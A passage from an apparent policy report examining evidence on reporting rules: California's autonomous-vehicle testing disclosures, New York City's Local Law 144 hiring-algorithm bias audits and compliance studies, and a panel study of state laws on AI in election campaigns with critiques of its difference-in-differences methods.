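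The reporting duty removed a few companies directly. In February 2020 the DMV revoked the permits of Roadstar.AI and Xmotors.AI because they had not filed their annual reports, according to The Robot Report's *Self-driving vehicles drove nearly 2.9M test miles in California*. But Xmotors had a permit again by March 2025, so it was willing to return under the same duty.

The mileage figures depend heavily on a few companies. Waymo and Cruise drove about four-fifths of the test miles in 2019. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, five weeks before the 2024 reporting year began, and driverless test miles then fell from 3.3 million to 0.6 million. For 2025, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog lists 3.3 million miles for Waymo and 1.2 million for Zoox, apparently counting only cars with a safety driver. One decision by either company could change the state's total by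 more than the combined mileage of all the smaller companies.

Test miles can also fall when a company succeeds and moves from testing to commercial driving. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) explains that the count leaves out commercial driving.

Even so, California's reporting duty evidently didn't drive every company away. The number of permit holders rose from 27 in March 2017 to at least 64 three years later, and annual test miles have more than quadrupled since 2018, while companies had to report every disengagement. It is much harder to tell whether testing would have grown faster without the duty, because companies don't have to report their test miles in Arizona or Texas. California's share of American testing could have fallen sharply while its own total rose.

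Some testing may well have moved from California to other states early on. Brookings' *The state of self-driving car laws across the U.S.* noted that growth in test miles in California slowed after September 2016, as more states passed laws to attract testing. Waymo alone drove 635,868 miles in California in 2016, but all companies together drove only about 500,000 in the year to November 2017, a fall of at least a fifth. But the next year, California's total quadrupled under the same reporting rules, while Arizona still required almost nothing of companies.

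### Trucks, Tesla and Pony.ai

Driverless trucks developed mostly outside California because, until April 28, 2026, the state banned autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds from its public roads. Kodiak, one of the leading driverless truck companies, worked in the Sunbelt, the warm states across the south of the country. *California sets rules for driverless trucking* (Cannon, 2026) reports that Kodiak's first operational deployment outside that region was a program in Ohio in 2026.

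The ban kept trucks out regardless of California's reporting rules, so companies' choices after it ended are better evidence of the rules' effect. Dnistran reported in *Self-Driving Trucks Are Already Hitting The Road In California* that Kodiak and Aurora had permits to test trucks with safety drivers by August 2026. They came within four months of the ban's end, although California's new reporting rules applied to them. At least two companies therefore found access to California's freight routes worth the paperwork. Others may have stayed away because of it, but there is no record of those decisions.

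Truck companies could also have chosen states based on their crash-reporting rules. About half the states require an immediate report of any crash, while Missouri allows 30 days, according to *Report highlights patchwork of autonomous truck policies* (Fisher, 2023). Ohio requires a report but sets no deadline. A company seems unlikely to reroute its trucks just to get a few more weeks to file a report.

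Tesla is a harder case. It runs a driverless taxi service in Texas, where companies needed no special state permit for AVs until May 2026. In California it has a permit to test with a safety driver, but it reported no test miles there for 2025. That total excludes any driving with Tesla's driver-assistance software, which can steer the car but needs constant human supervision. The DMV counts only testing at Level 3 or above on the standard scale of automation, where the car handles the whole driving task at least some of the time. Uber made much the same argument in 2016, claiming that its cars fell outside the state's testing rules because a human had to supervise them, but it lost.

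California's permit system gives Tesla a substantial reason to prefer Texas, where it also has its headquarters. Since April 2026, a company must drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver under a testing permit before California will let it test or operate ordinary cars without a safety driver. But Tesla also had a reason to dislike the reports, since journalists would have compared its disengagements with Waymo's. The publicity from reporting could plausibly have mattered more to Tesla than to any of the other companies, and either the permit system or the reports could explain its choice of Texas.

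Pony.ai lost its driverless permit after reporting a crash in 2021, and later resumed testing with safety drivers. The DMV suspended it again over safety violations involving those drivers, and reinstated it at the end of the year. The company has since moved its operations out of California and now runs cars in China, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, though it still had a California testing permit in October 2026. Reporting may have contributed to the move, because the DMV first acted on a crash that the company had reported. But Pony.ai had also lost permission to test twice and had a very large market in China, and either could have been reason enough to leave.

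Texas may eventually provide a better test. If its new authorization rules deter companies, some should leave or postpone their plans. But those rules became enforceable 30 days after California rewrote its own, so comparing the two states would mix the effects of both changes.

### Roads, weather and engineers

Companies prefer some places for reasons that have nothing to do with reporting, such as weather. Dry, sunny states suit a company that wants to start a regular service early. But Uber praised Pittsburgh for its "challenging roads and often varied weather", and San Francisco for its bicycles, dense traffic and narrow lanes, because the software learned more in difficult conditions.

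Companies found Pittsburgh attractive partly for the engineers at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. According to The Regulatory Review's *State Regulation Fosters Autonomous Vehicle Development*, the city's mayor, William Peduto, said that companies also look for clear rules and for officials with experience of testing. Pittsburgh requires an annual report on where companies test, how many serious crashes they have and how many jobs they support. The city uses the reports to advertise the jobs, so the reporting requirement partly serves to promote the industry.

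Customers matter more in choosing a location once a company starts selling rides, since a robotaxi service has to go where people will pay for it. States can also attract companies with public support. In 2018, Arizona set up the Institute of Automated Mobility, led by officials and academics, to do research and develop infrastructure. If a state offers companies a research partner and also requires few reports, a study that looked only at reporting rules would wrongly credit those rules with attracting companies that came for the partner.

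The Eno Center for Transportation's *Striking a Balance* (2017) argues that autonomous vehicle laws don't inherently attract or deter companies, and that research institutions, good roads, skilled workers and certainty about the rules matter more. But its example of New York suggests that an expensive enough rule would deter them. In 2017 New York required companies to pay for a police escort on every test. Eno calculated that Waymo would have paid $2.06 million for escorts if it had driven its 635,868 California miles from 2016 in New York. This assumes that Waymo drove half the miles on freeways at 55 miles per hour and half on city streets at 25, which would have required about 18,500 hours of escorts at $92.73 an hour, plus 53.5 cents a mile.

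That is almost as many hours as NHTSA expects the whole industry to spend on federal crash reports in a year. Reporting is much less of a burden than escorts, bans or long waits for permits, so reporting rules alone should lead few companies to test elsewhere. Audi applied to test in New York even though the state required police escorts.

### What the statistical studies measure

No published study has isolated the effect of reporting rules on where driverless car companies test. Researchers would need each company's test miles by state and month, including in states that don't require companies to report them. California also introduced its reporting rule together with its permits, which makes their effects hard to separate.

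The statistical work instead examines why states pass driverless car laws. *Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy* combines interviews with an analysis of pairs of states, which tests whether one state's policy choices follow another's. It finds substantial evidence that states learn from each other, with help from intergovernmental organizations and private companies. It also considers competition between states as a possible motive.

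If companies help to spread laws, the effect of rules on where they test is harder to study, because a state may adopt light reporting at the request of a company already testing there. A researcher who found more testing in states with light rules might then wrongly conclude that the rules had attracted the companies. States also learn from one another's accidents. Members of Pennsylvania's task force told the NTSB that the crash in Tempe, Arizona, had significantly influenced their guidance, so the crash affected policy in a state that researchers might have used for comparison.

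The group of states without new rules also keeps changing. In 2025, legislators in 25 states introduced 67 bills on autonomous vehicles, according to States Newsroom's *With more self-driving cars on the road* (2025).

### A freeway ban that reached other states

One state's decision can change what a company does in other states. In 2023, Cruise stopped running its driverless cars nationwide after losing its California permits.

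In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, Fortune reported that month. Although no other state had ordered it to, Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every state, for the second time that year. It continued to drive on city streets.

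Suppose that Waymo's cars had been driving 100,000 freeway miles a week in California and 60,000 in Arizona, both invented figures. After the pause both are zero. In thousands of miles, a researcher using Arizona as the comparison would calculate

(0 − 100) − (0 − 60) = −40,

and conclude that the order had removed 40,000 miles of freeway driving a week. If the order caused the national pause, it removed 160,000. The same error would affect a study of safety, because any freeway crashes that the order prevented in Arizona would look like an improvement that had happened without it.

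Neither Arizona nor Texas can serve as an unaffected comparison for Waymo's freeway driving after that date. Researchers could instead compare Waymo with other companies, since the order applied only to Waymo. But its competitors also drive past construction zones and may have changed their own software when they heard what had happened.

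## Compliance checks on hiring algorithms and public registers

Rejected job applicants seldom learn whether a program or a person made the decision, so anyone who wants to know how software that ranks applicants treats people depends heavily on what employers publish. Since July 2023, New York City has required some employers to publish the results of a yearly test for racial and sex bias. Researchers and a state auditor have tried to find out whether employers comply, but this has been difficult, mainly because each employer decides for itself whether the rule applies.

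### What Local Law 144 requires

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and it took effect on July 5, 2023, after two postponements. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) writes the detailed rules and enforces them. Public comments on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* show why employers want such tools. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year.

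The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions. It places no duty on software vendors, although most employers lease their tools from them. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires employers to have an independent auditor test the tool, and to stop using it if the latest audit is more than a year old. The auditor can't have helped to build, sell or use the tool, or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor.

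The audit centers on the impact ratio. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and divides it by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women move forward, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. US regulators have long used 0.80 as a rule of thumb, the "four-fifths rule", and treat a lower ratio as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.30 satisfies this law by publishing that ratio, though it may face trouble under federal law.

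Some tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor counts the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. That can hide a large gap, because few employers interview half of the people who apply. In this invented case, the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers out of 200:

| | Applicants | Score above the median | Interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
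| Men | 100 | 52 | 14 |
| Women | 100 | 48 | 6 |
| Women's impact ratio | | 0.92 | 0.43 |

The audit would report 0.92, although men were more than twice as likely to get an interview.

The employer must post the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, rate and impact ratio for each group, the number of people whose race or sex is unknown, and the date it began using the tool in the jobs section of its website. It doesn't have to send the audit to the city. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it, through its website, the job posting, mail or e-mail. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

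### Who decides whether a tool counts

The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgment or "substantially" assists it. Under DCWP's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

Suppose two banks lease the same résumé-scoring program. The first gives the score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and references 25%. It needs an audit because the score counts more than any other factor. The second gives the score and the interview 40% each and references 20%, so it doesn't need an audit as long as it never uses the score to overrule the other two. Each bank decides privately whether it needs an audit, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision.

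The definition also covers a tool only if a computer at least partly chose the inputs or their weights, so a scoring formula whose weights a manager set by hand falls outside the law, even if the manager meant to discriminate. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, attribute the narrow scope to industry lobbying during the drafting of the rules, and report that most companies concluded their tools were exempt. They sent 42 invitations, interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners between July and December 2023, and analyzed 46 public comments on the final draft.

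The evidence on how many companies claimed an exemption comes from testimony, since nobody has a list of tools and employers' reasons for not auditing them. Auditors have a stake in the question because they lose business when employers decide they don't need an audit, and some of the researchers had commented on the draft alongside civil society groups. But the conclusion fits what employers have said when asked directly.

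### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked compliance with the law from a job seeker's position. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it leans toward professional jobs. The students collected documents that looked relevant, the researchers removed those unrelated to the law, and Consumer Reports e-mailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

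The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both.

The compliance rate could be anywhere from 5%, if all 267 employers used covered tools, to 100%, if only the 14 that posted audits did. An employer with no audit on its website may have used a covered tool and ignored the law. It may also use no automated tool, have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or have posted the audit somewhere that a student couldn't find in half an hour. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, meaning that an outsider can confirm that a firm complied but can never confirm that it didn't.

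A missing notice proves even less, since employers may send notices to applicants individually and the students did not apply for any jobs.

Nobody can calculate a capture rate for Local Law 144 because nobody has independently counted New York's hiring tools. For harm in hospitals, doctors made that kind of count by reviewing patients' records.

Of the 26 employers that replied to Consumer Reports, 23 said the law did not apply to them. These replies are the best direct evidence that employers' discretion causes many of the missing reports. They don't show how many of the 23 were right, and employers that knew they were breaking the law had good reason not to reply.

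Job seekers would have had trouble finding even what employers had published. Students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 to 19 pages. Some employers put the audit in a page footer, or among privacy notices and diversity statements. One posted an audit under a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports from 31 organizations, covering 116 audits, each of a particular tool for a particular job. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had posted an audit. Gerchick works at the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discriminatory hiring software, but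 the team published its data and code for others to check.

In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios among 386. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because an audit that covers every category in DCWP's rules contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of them. If 2.3% of ratios were low, as in the earlier sample, and low ratios occurred independently, about 42% of complete audits would contain at least one.

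A single low ratio may also be due to chance. In the worked example in DCWP's own rules, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women and 215 of 412 white men, which gives the women a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more woman would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids drawing conclusions from a handful of people, but it often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the published results.

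Missing information about applicants is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered those whose details were recorded. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The race of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the Black selection rate would be 45 / 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If the tool selected them all instead, the ratio would be 1.27.

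Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the extreme case where every unknown applicant is assigned to one group. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, the share was 28%.

Some audits had little connection to real hiring. The rules allow invented "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants for a meaningful test, and 16% of the reports used it. At least one auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores, which can't show how the tool scores people. Employers that lease the same tool may also pool their data. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that apparently contained results from the same analysis. Readers often couldn't tell how much of an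 audit's data came from the company that posted it.

### One problem or seventeen

All these researchers worked from public websites. The New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, could also examine how the city enforces the law. The Comptroller's report, published in December 2025, covers July 2023 to June 2025.

DCWP checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible breaches, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the possible breaches concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. Both authors work for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick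 and colleagues' collection and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

The 17 possible breaches may involve fewer than 17 companies, because one company can have several, and DCWP has not confirmed them. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit. The comparison therefore shows that the city missed faults in the reports it read, but it doesn't cover employers that published no report.

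The city relied on complaints to find those employers, and the complaint system barely worked. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 telephone line to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Even a working system would have produced few complaints, since applicants can't complain about a tool the employer hasn't disclosed.

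Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, addressed the City Council six months before the Comptroller's report. Mayuga, then head of DCWP, said that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law and had not had many complaints. Mayuga also said that it would continue with an "education-first approach". DCWP later told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but most complaints were not reaching it, so it would have seen little evidence either way.

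DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and check whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to search proactively for employers that hadn't complied, or to investigate all the possible breaches the Comptroller had found.

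The agency became more aggressive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws.

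This shift could help reveal past non-compliance. If many employers that had posted no audits start posting them in 2027, and the legal definition hasn't changed, some of them were probably breaking the law before. But cautious employers may also start posting audits that the law doesn't require, so the increase would not be an exact count of past violations.

### Dropped, changed or defined out

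An employer with a biased tool could respond to Local Law 144 by dropping the tool, fixing it, or arranging its hiring so that the law doesn't apply. Only the first two responses could reduce discrimination by the tool.

One employer told Consumer Reports that it used automated tools on applicants elsewhere but not for New York City jobs, in order to comply with the city's rule. This is a small version of what people feared would happen with driverless cars, though switching off a feature for one city's job postings is much cheaper than moving a test fleet to Arizona.

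Whether New York applicants benefited depends on what replaced the software. The law does not require disclosure of bias among human reviewers, who may discriminate more or less than the software did.

There is no good evidence that employers fixed their tools. Comparing audits from one year to the next might provide some, but Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other 12 employers may have dropped the tool, redefined it or simply failed to renew the audit. The follow-ups are also hard to compare with the originals. Some used data from the same period as the previous audit, so they could not show any later improvement in the tool. The reports also lacked version numbers, so readers could not use them to check whether the vendor had changed the software. Several employers posted the new audit at the old web address, and the earlier results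 would have been lost if the researchers hadn't saved copies.

The strongest evidence, from the 23 replies and Groves and colleagues' interviews, is of employers defining their tools as outside the law. Some employers also seem to have withheld bad results. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to publish them. The auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below four-fifths, which is hard to reconcile with the mostly favorable ratios on employers' websites. Wright and colleagues describe an employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before their study began. The employer did not answer their questions and may have stopped using the tool.

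Employers have a financial incentive not to publish low impact ratios. The largest possible fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 × 365, or $547,500 a year. If the chance of that fine were 1%, the expected cost would be $5,475. Publishing a low impact ratio gives federal regulators and rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination case that could cost far more. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms test less when they must publish the results, and in New York employers can also test and then hide the result. As with the surgeons' report cards, the published figures may look good because unfavorable cases are missing.

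### What a test of discrimination would need

Existing studies of New York City's Local Law 144 measure whether employers post the bias audits and notices it requires. No study has measured hiring discrimination in the city before and after the law and compared the change with that in a city without such a law.

Such a study could use fictitious applications. Researchers would send employers in New York and, say, Chicago pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's apparent race, and record who gets a call back. They would do this before and after the law, then subtract Chicago's change in the racial gap from New York's. If about 10% of applications get a call back and the applications are independent, detecting a change of two percentage points in the gap would take roughly 7,200 applications for each race in each city and period, or 57,600 in all. Half of these would have to be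 sent before the law took effect, which is no longer possible.

Vendors' records are more promising. A company that sells the same tool to employers in both cities may still have each applicant's score, location and outcome from before the law, along with the software version. Researchers would also need applicants' race and sex, which are missing for many people, and a way to include employers that dropped the tool, since those firms reacted most strongly. Vendors would have to hand over records that could expose their customers to lawsuits.

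The "before" period should end in 2021, because employers knew about the law from late that year and the rules changed several times before they took effect. But part of that baseline would fall in the pandemic, when hiring was abnormal everywhere, and probably in different ways in the two cities.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees. Without data from another city, the study can describe those effects but can't separate the influence of Local Law 144 from other changes in hiring.

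### Colorado's unused impact assessments

Colorado's AI act, passed in 2024, was broader than New York's law. It covered decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important matters, and put duties on developers as well as on the companies that use their systems. Most users of a covered system would have had to assess its effects every year and tell the state's attorney general if they discovered that it had discriminated. The attorney general could also have demanded the assessments and compared them across companies, whereas employers in New York don't send their audits to anyone.

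None of this came into force. At the start of 2026, *Labor & Employment Law Roundup* (2026) still gave June as the act's starting date. *Navigating the New Landscape* (2026) notes that a state policy workgroup unanimously backed a revised framework in March. The legislature then replaced the act with one that does not require impact assessments. Researchers therefore have no Colorado assessments to count or compare with hiring outcomes.

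Colorado is not a clean comparison for New York either. Companies had two years to prepare for the 2024 act, and some may have tested or abandoned tools because they expected it to take effect. If they did, treating Colorado as a state without a rule would make New York's law look less effective than it was.

California may offer a better chance for a before-and-after comparison. Its privacy agency has adopted rules on the use of automated technology in significant decisions, including hiring, firing and pay, which take effect on January 1, 2027. Researchers have until the end of 2026 to collect their own baseline data, and after that they would depend on whatever records employers and vendors have kept. Several states adopted laws on AI in election campaigns at different dates, which has already allowed a comparison of this kind.

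### Counting the government's own algorithms

Some governments also publish registers of the algorithms their agencies use. These registers can have the same scope problem as Local Law 144, because officials won't list a spreadsheet formula or a fraud score if they don't think of it as an algorithm. But an auditor with access to the agencies can count the systems independently, which nobody has done for New York's employers.

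The Dutch government opened a public algorithm register in December 2022. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organizations which AI systems they were using or developing. They named 433, and about 5% of these were in the register. The true share may be lower, because the organizations could also have left systems out of their answers to the auditors.

Britain requires central government departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools under a common standard. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025 and criticized the slow progress. An earlier National Audit Office survey had found that 37% of 87 public bodies were using AI, typically for one or two purposes. The two figures can't be used to calculate the share of tools with published records, because the survey and the publication requirement cover different bodies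 and systems.

New York City has its own register under Local Law 35, which requires city agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. City & State (2026) reports that the city relies on agencies to disclose their own tools, and quotes a city spokesman saying that the report published in March documented a record number. Agencies may have bought more tools or become better at listing the ones they had. Telling which would require an independent count, repeated every few years.

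## A panel study of state laws on AI in election campaigns

A law that makes campaigns label AI-generated material is a reporting rule meant to inform voters. Between 2019 and 2025, 26 US states passed laws on AI in election material. Twenty-four of them require labels, while Texas and Minnesota ban some content. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) used the different adoption dates to test whether campaigns publish less AI material once a law applies to them. Their paper appears to be the only one so far to estimate the effects of state AI laws with a panel study, which follows the same places over several years.

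Most of the laws are narrow. They typically cover "materially deceptive" content, such as a fake video of a candidate confessing to a crime, and many apply only in the 90 days before an election. In many states a campaign can still run the fake if it carries a warning, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle to keep up* (2026). Penalties range from none in Nevada to a maximum of five years in prison in Mississippi.

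### Finding AI in campaign material

Gueorguieva and colleagues collected the websites, emails and X posts of 12,977 candidates for federal, state and mayoral office from 2023 to 2025. Many of these campaigns had ended, so the researchers recovered some deleted websites from the Internet Archive. The dataset contains 29,996 pieces of text and 104,562 images.

Pangram, a commercial detector, scored each text from 0 (no AI help) to 1 (entirely AI-written). OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini classified each image as AI-made or not. The study combined these results into a score between 0 and 1 for each candidate. Candidates for the US House averaged 0.062 in 2024.

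The researchers relied on independent evaluations of Pangram that had found few false alarms. They tested the image detector themselves on 340 images from an earlier study of X posts, half of them labeled as AI-made. The detector disagreed with the labels on 21.7% of the images. It missed about 56 of the 170 AI images (a third) and wrongly flagged about 18 of the other 170 (a tenth).

Yet it flagged only 6.1% of the campaign images. If it had wrongly flagged a tenth of the real photographs, as it did in the test, it would have flagged more than 6.1% even if no campaign had used AI. Campaign photographs must therefore be easier to recognize as real than the test images, but many of the flagged images could still be genuine.

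Such errors make a real effect of the laws look smaller. With the error rates from the test, a true drop of 10 percentage points in the share of AI images would show up as a drop of about 5.6 points. The errors don't by themselves create a false effect, provided they are equally common in every state and year.

### The estimates

Gueorguieva and colleagues used a regression with two-way fixed effects, which extends difference-in-differences to many places and dates. It gives each state its own constant, which removes lasting differences between states, and each election year its own constant, which removes nationwide changes such as cheaper AI tools. The regression then compares how candidates' scores changed in states where a law had taken effect with how they changed elsewhere. It also adjusts for party, campaign funds and whether the candidate already held the office.

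| Candidates | Number | Difference under a law | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,175 | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
| Federal | 817 | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | 6,205 | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Mayoral | 144 | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

Only the federal estimate is distinguishable from zero. Gueorguieva and colleagues call the pooled difference essentially zero and the federal one modest, and say that neither is evidence that the laws changed what candidates did.

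The estimated effects are larger than those descriptions suggest. The researchers applied a logarithm-like transformation to the scores and read the results as roughly proportional differences, which would make −0.035 a fall of 3.5%. But the transformation barely changes numbers this small, and the untransformed scores also gave −0.035. The fall is therefore 3.5 points on a 100-point scale, more than half the average House candidate's score of about 6. Read the same way, the interval for the pooled estimate runs from the disappearance of nearly all AI content to an increase of more than a third, so the study can't rule out a large effect in either direction.

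### Why a simpler regression gives the opposite sign

Another regression in the same paper gives the opposite result. In it, candidates' scores were 0.003 higher in states with disclosure laws (interval 0.000 to 0.007) and 0.009 higher in states with bans (0.002 to 0.015), or about 6% and 15% more AI content.

That regression allows for differences between states but assumes they are unrelated to which states have laws. If legislators tend to act where AI campaigning is already common, the assumption fails. Suppose that AI makes up 8% of campaign content in one state, and 9% the next year, after it passes a law. In a state without a law the share goes from 4% to 6%. A comparison of the two states in the second year puts the one with the law 3 points higher. Subtracting the changes gives

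(9 − 8) − (6 − 4) = −1,

so the law appears to have reduced AI content by a point. The first comparison uses only the second year's figures, so it mixes the law's effect with the gap that already existed between the states. The subtraction removes that gap, which makes it the better guide. The figure for bans is especially weak, since it comes from Texas and Minnesota alone.

### Nine special elections

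The federal result rests on very little evidence. To estimate a law's effect, the regression needs federal candidates from the same state both with and without the law. Of the 956 federal candidates the study lists, 938 ran in 2024. If all of a state's federal candidates ran that year, the regression cannot separate the effect of its law from the state's own constant.

The other 18 candidates ran in nine special elections for the House, three in 2023 and six in 2025. All the "before" figures come from the six who ran in 2023. Utah appears to be the only state that held one of these special elections before it had a law and a general election afterward. Its special election was in November 2023, and it passed its law in March 2024. The estimate for federal candidates therefore depends largely on how AI use changed in Utah compared with Virginia and Rhode Island, which also held special elections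 in 2023 but had no law in 2023 or 2024.

An interval calculated from one adopting state is probably far too narrow. Gueorguieva and colleagues tried nine alternative versions of the analysis, and those they describe showed similar or larger falls, but every version uses the same few special elections. They also tested three levels of office separately. If the laws had no effect at any level, three independent tests would have about a 14% chance of producing at least one significant result.

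The size of the federal estimate is another reason for doubt. For the estimate to be right, a narrow labeling law would have to matter two and a half times as much as incumbency, the strongest predictor of AI use in the simpler regression, where challengers scored 0.014 higher than incumbents.

The state-level estimate has a broader base, though most states elect legislators only in even years and so depend on special elections for a second observation. Across all offices, 14 states changed status during the study. Texas and Minnesota, whose laws are bans, did not, so the estimates describe disclosure laws even though the regression pools them with bans.

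### Labels, not quantities

A campaign can fully comply with a disclosure law by labeling its AI content, without using any less of it. A successful law might therefore produce a result near zero.

These scores would barely change even if a law did discourage deceptive content. If 5% of AI content were deceptive and a law eliminated half of that deceptive content, a score of 0.060 would fall to 0.0585. The pooled interval extends about 27 times the size of that drop on each side of the estimate. The study also left out video, where deceptive imitations of candidates are most likely to appear.

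Laws may change the kind of AI content instead of the amount. In a report by Michigan Public (2026), Matthew Bierlein, a state representative who co-sponsored Michigan's law, says the law is why AI ads there are obvious jokes instead of realistic fakes. Bierlein has an interest in saying so, and a score that counts all AI content alike could not test his claim.

The best direct evidence on disclosure comes from a smaller check. Gueorguieva and colleagues examined 505 X posts with images that the detector had flagged and found no label from the candidate or from X on any of them. Only one campaign website acknowledged using AI. These findings don't establish that anyone broke the law, because the researchers didn't judge which images were deceptive, and some were probably ordinary photographs. The researchers also didn't compare labeling in states with and without a law.

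Campaigns have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. Kuckuk (2025), in slides for Vermont legislators, warned that a label may hurt the campaign that uses it. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identified at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI by early September 2026, and 69% had no disclaimer. The true share without a disclaimer is probably higher, because the project found some of the ads by searching for disclaimers. Researchers could sort such ads by state and date to test whether labels became more common after a law took effect.

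### Which states had a law, and when

The study's dates for the laws are also uncertain. Public Citizen's *Tracker* shows that Michigan enacted its law in November 2023, but Gueorguieva and colleagues list January 1, 2023, their default when they could not find the exact date. They date California's law to January 2024, although the state enacted that bill in September 2024 and had already passed an election deepfake law in 2019. A federal court blocked much of the 2024 law within months, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Researchers could reasonably treat California as regulated throughout the study or as hardly regulated at all.

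Website text rarely shows when a campaign wrote it, so the researchers counted all of it as covered wherever a law existed, even if the law applied for only 90 days. They reasoned that a law might affect a campaign outside its strict limits. If it doesn't, the estimates are too close to zero.

### When earlier adopters serve as the comparison

Two-way fixed effects is also flawed when places adopt a rule at different dates. Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, showed that the estimate is a weighted average of every two-group comparison the data allow. In some of these, the comparison state already has the law. Economists call this a "forbidden comparison", because any growth in the law's effect in that state is mistaken for a change that would have happened anyway.

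In a made-up example, three states adopt a law, one each in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Without the law, 10% of campaign content would be AI-made in every state and year. The law cuts this share by 1 percentage point in its first year, 2 in its second and 4 in its third.

| State | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts in 2023 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Adopts in 2024 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Adopts in 2025 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

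The law reduces AI content in every state and year that it applies. For these figures, the two-way fixed effects estimate equals the average of two comparisons, both with the 2023 adopter. When the 2024 adopter passes its law, its share falls by 1 while the 2023 adopter's also falls by 1, a difference of 0. When the 2025 adopter passes its law, its share falls by 1 while the 2023 adopter's falls by 2, a difference of +1. The estimate is

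(0 + 1) / 2 = +0.5,

which means that the law appears to increase AI content by half a point.

The error comes from the 2023 adopter's third year, when a fall of 4 points gets a weight of −½ in the average and so counts as a rise of 2. *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2021) warns that the later years of early adopters often get negative weights when a data set has few years before the rule. The election study covers only three years, and some of its states had laws from the start.

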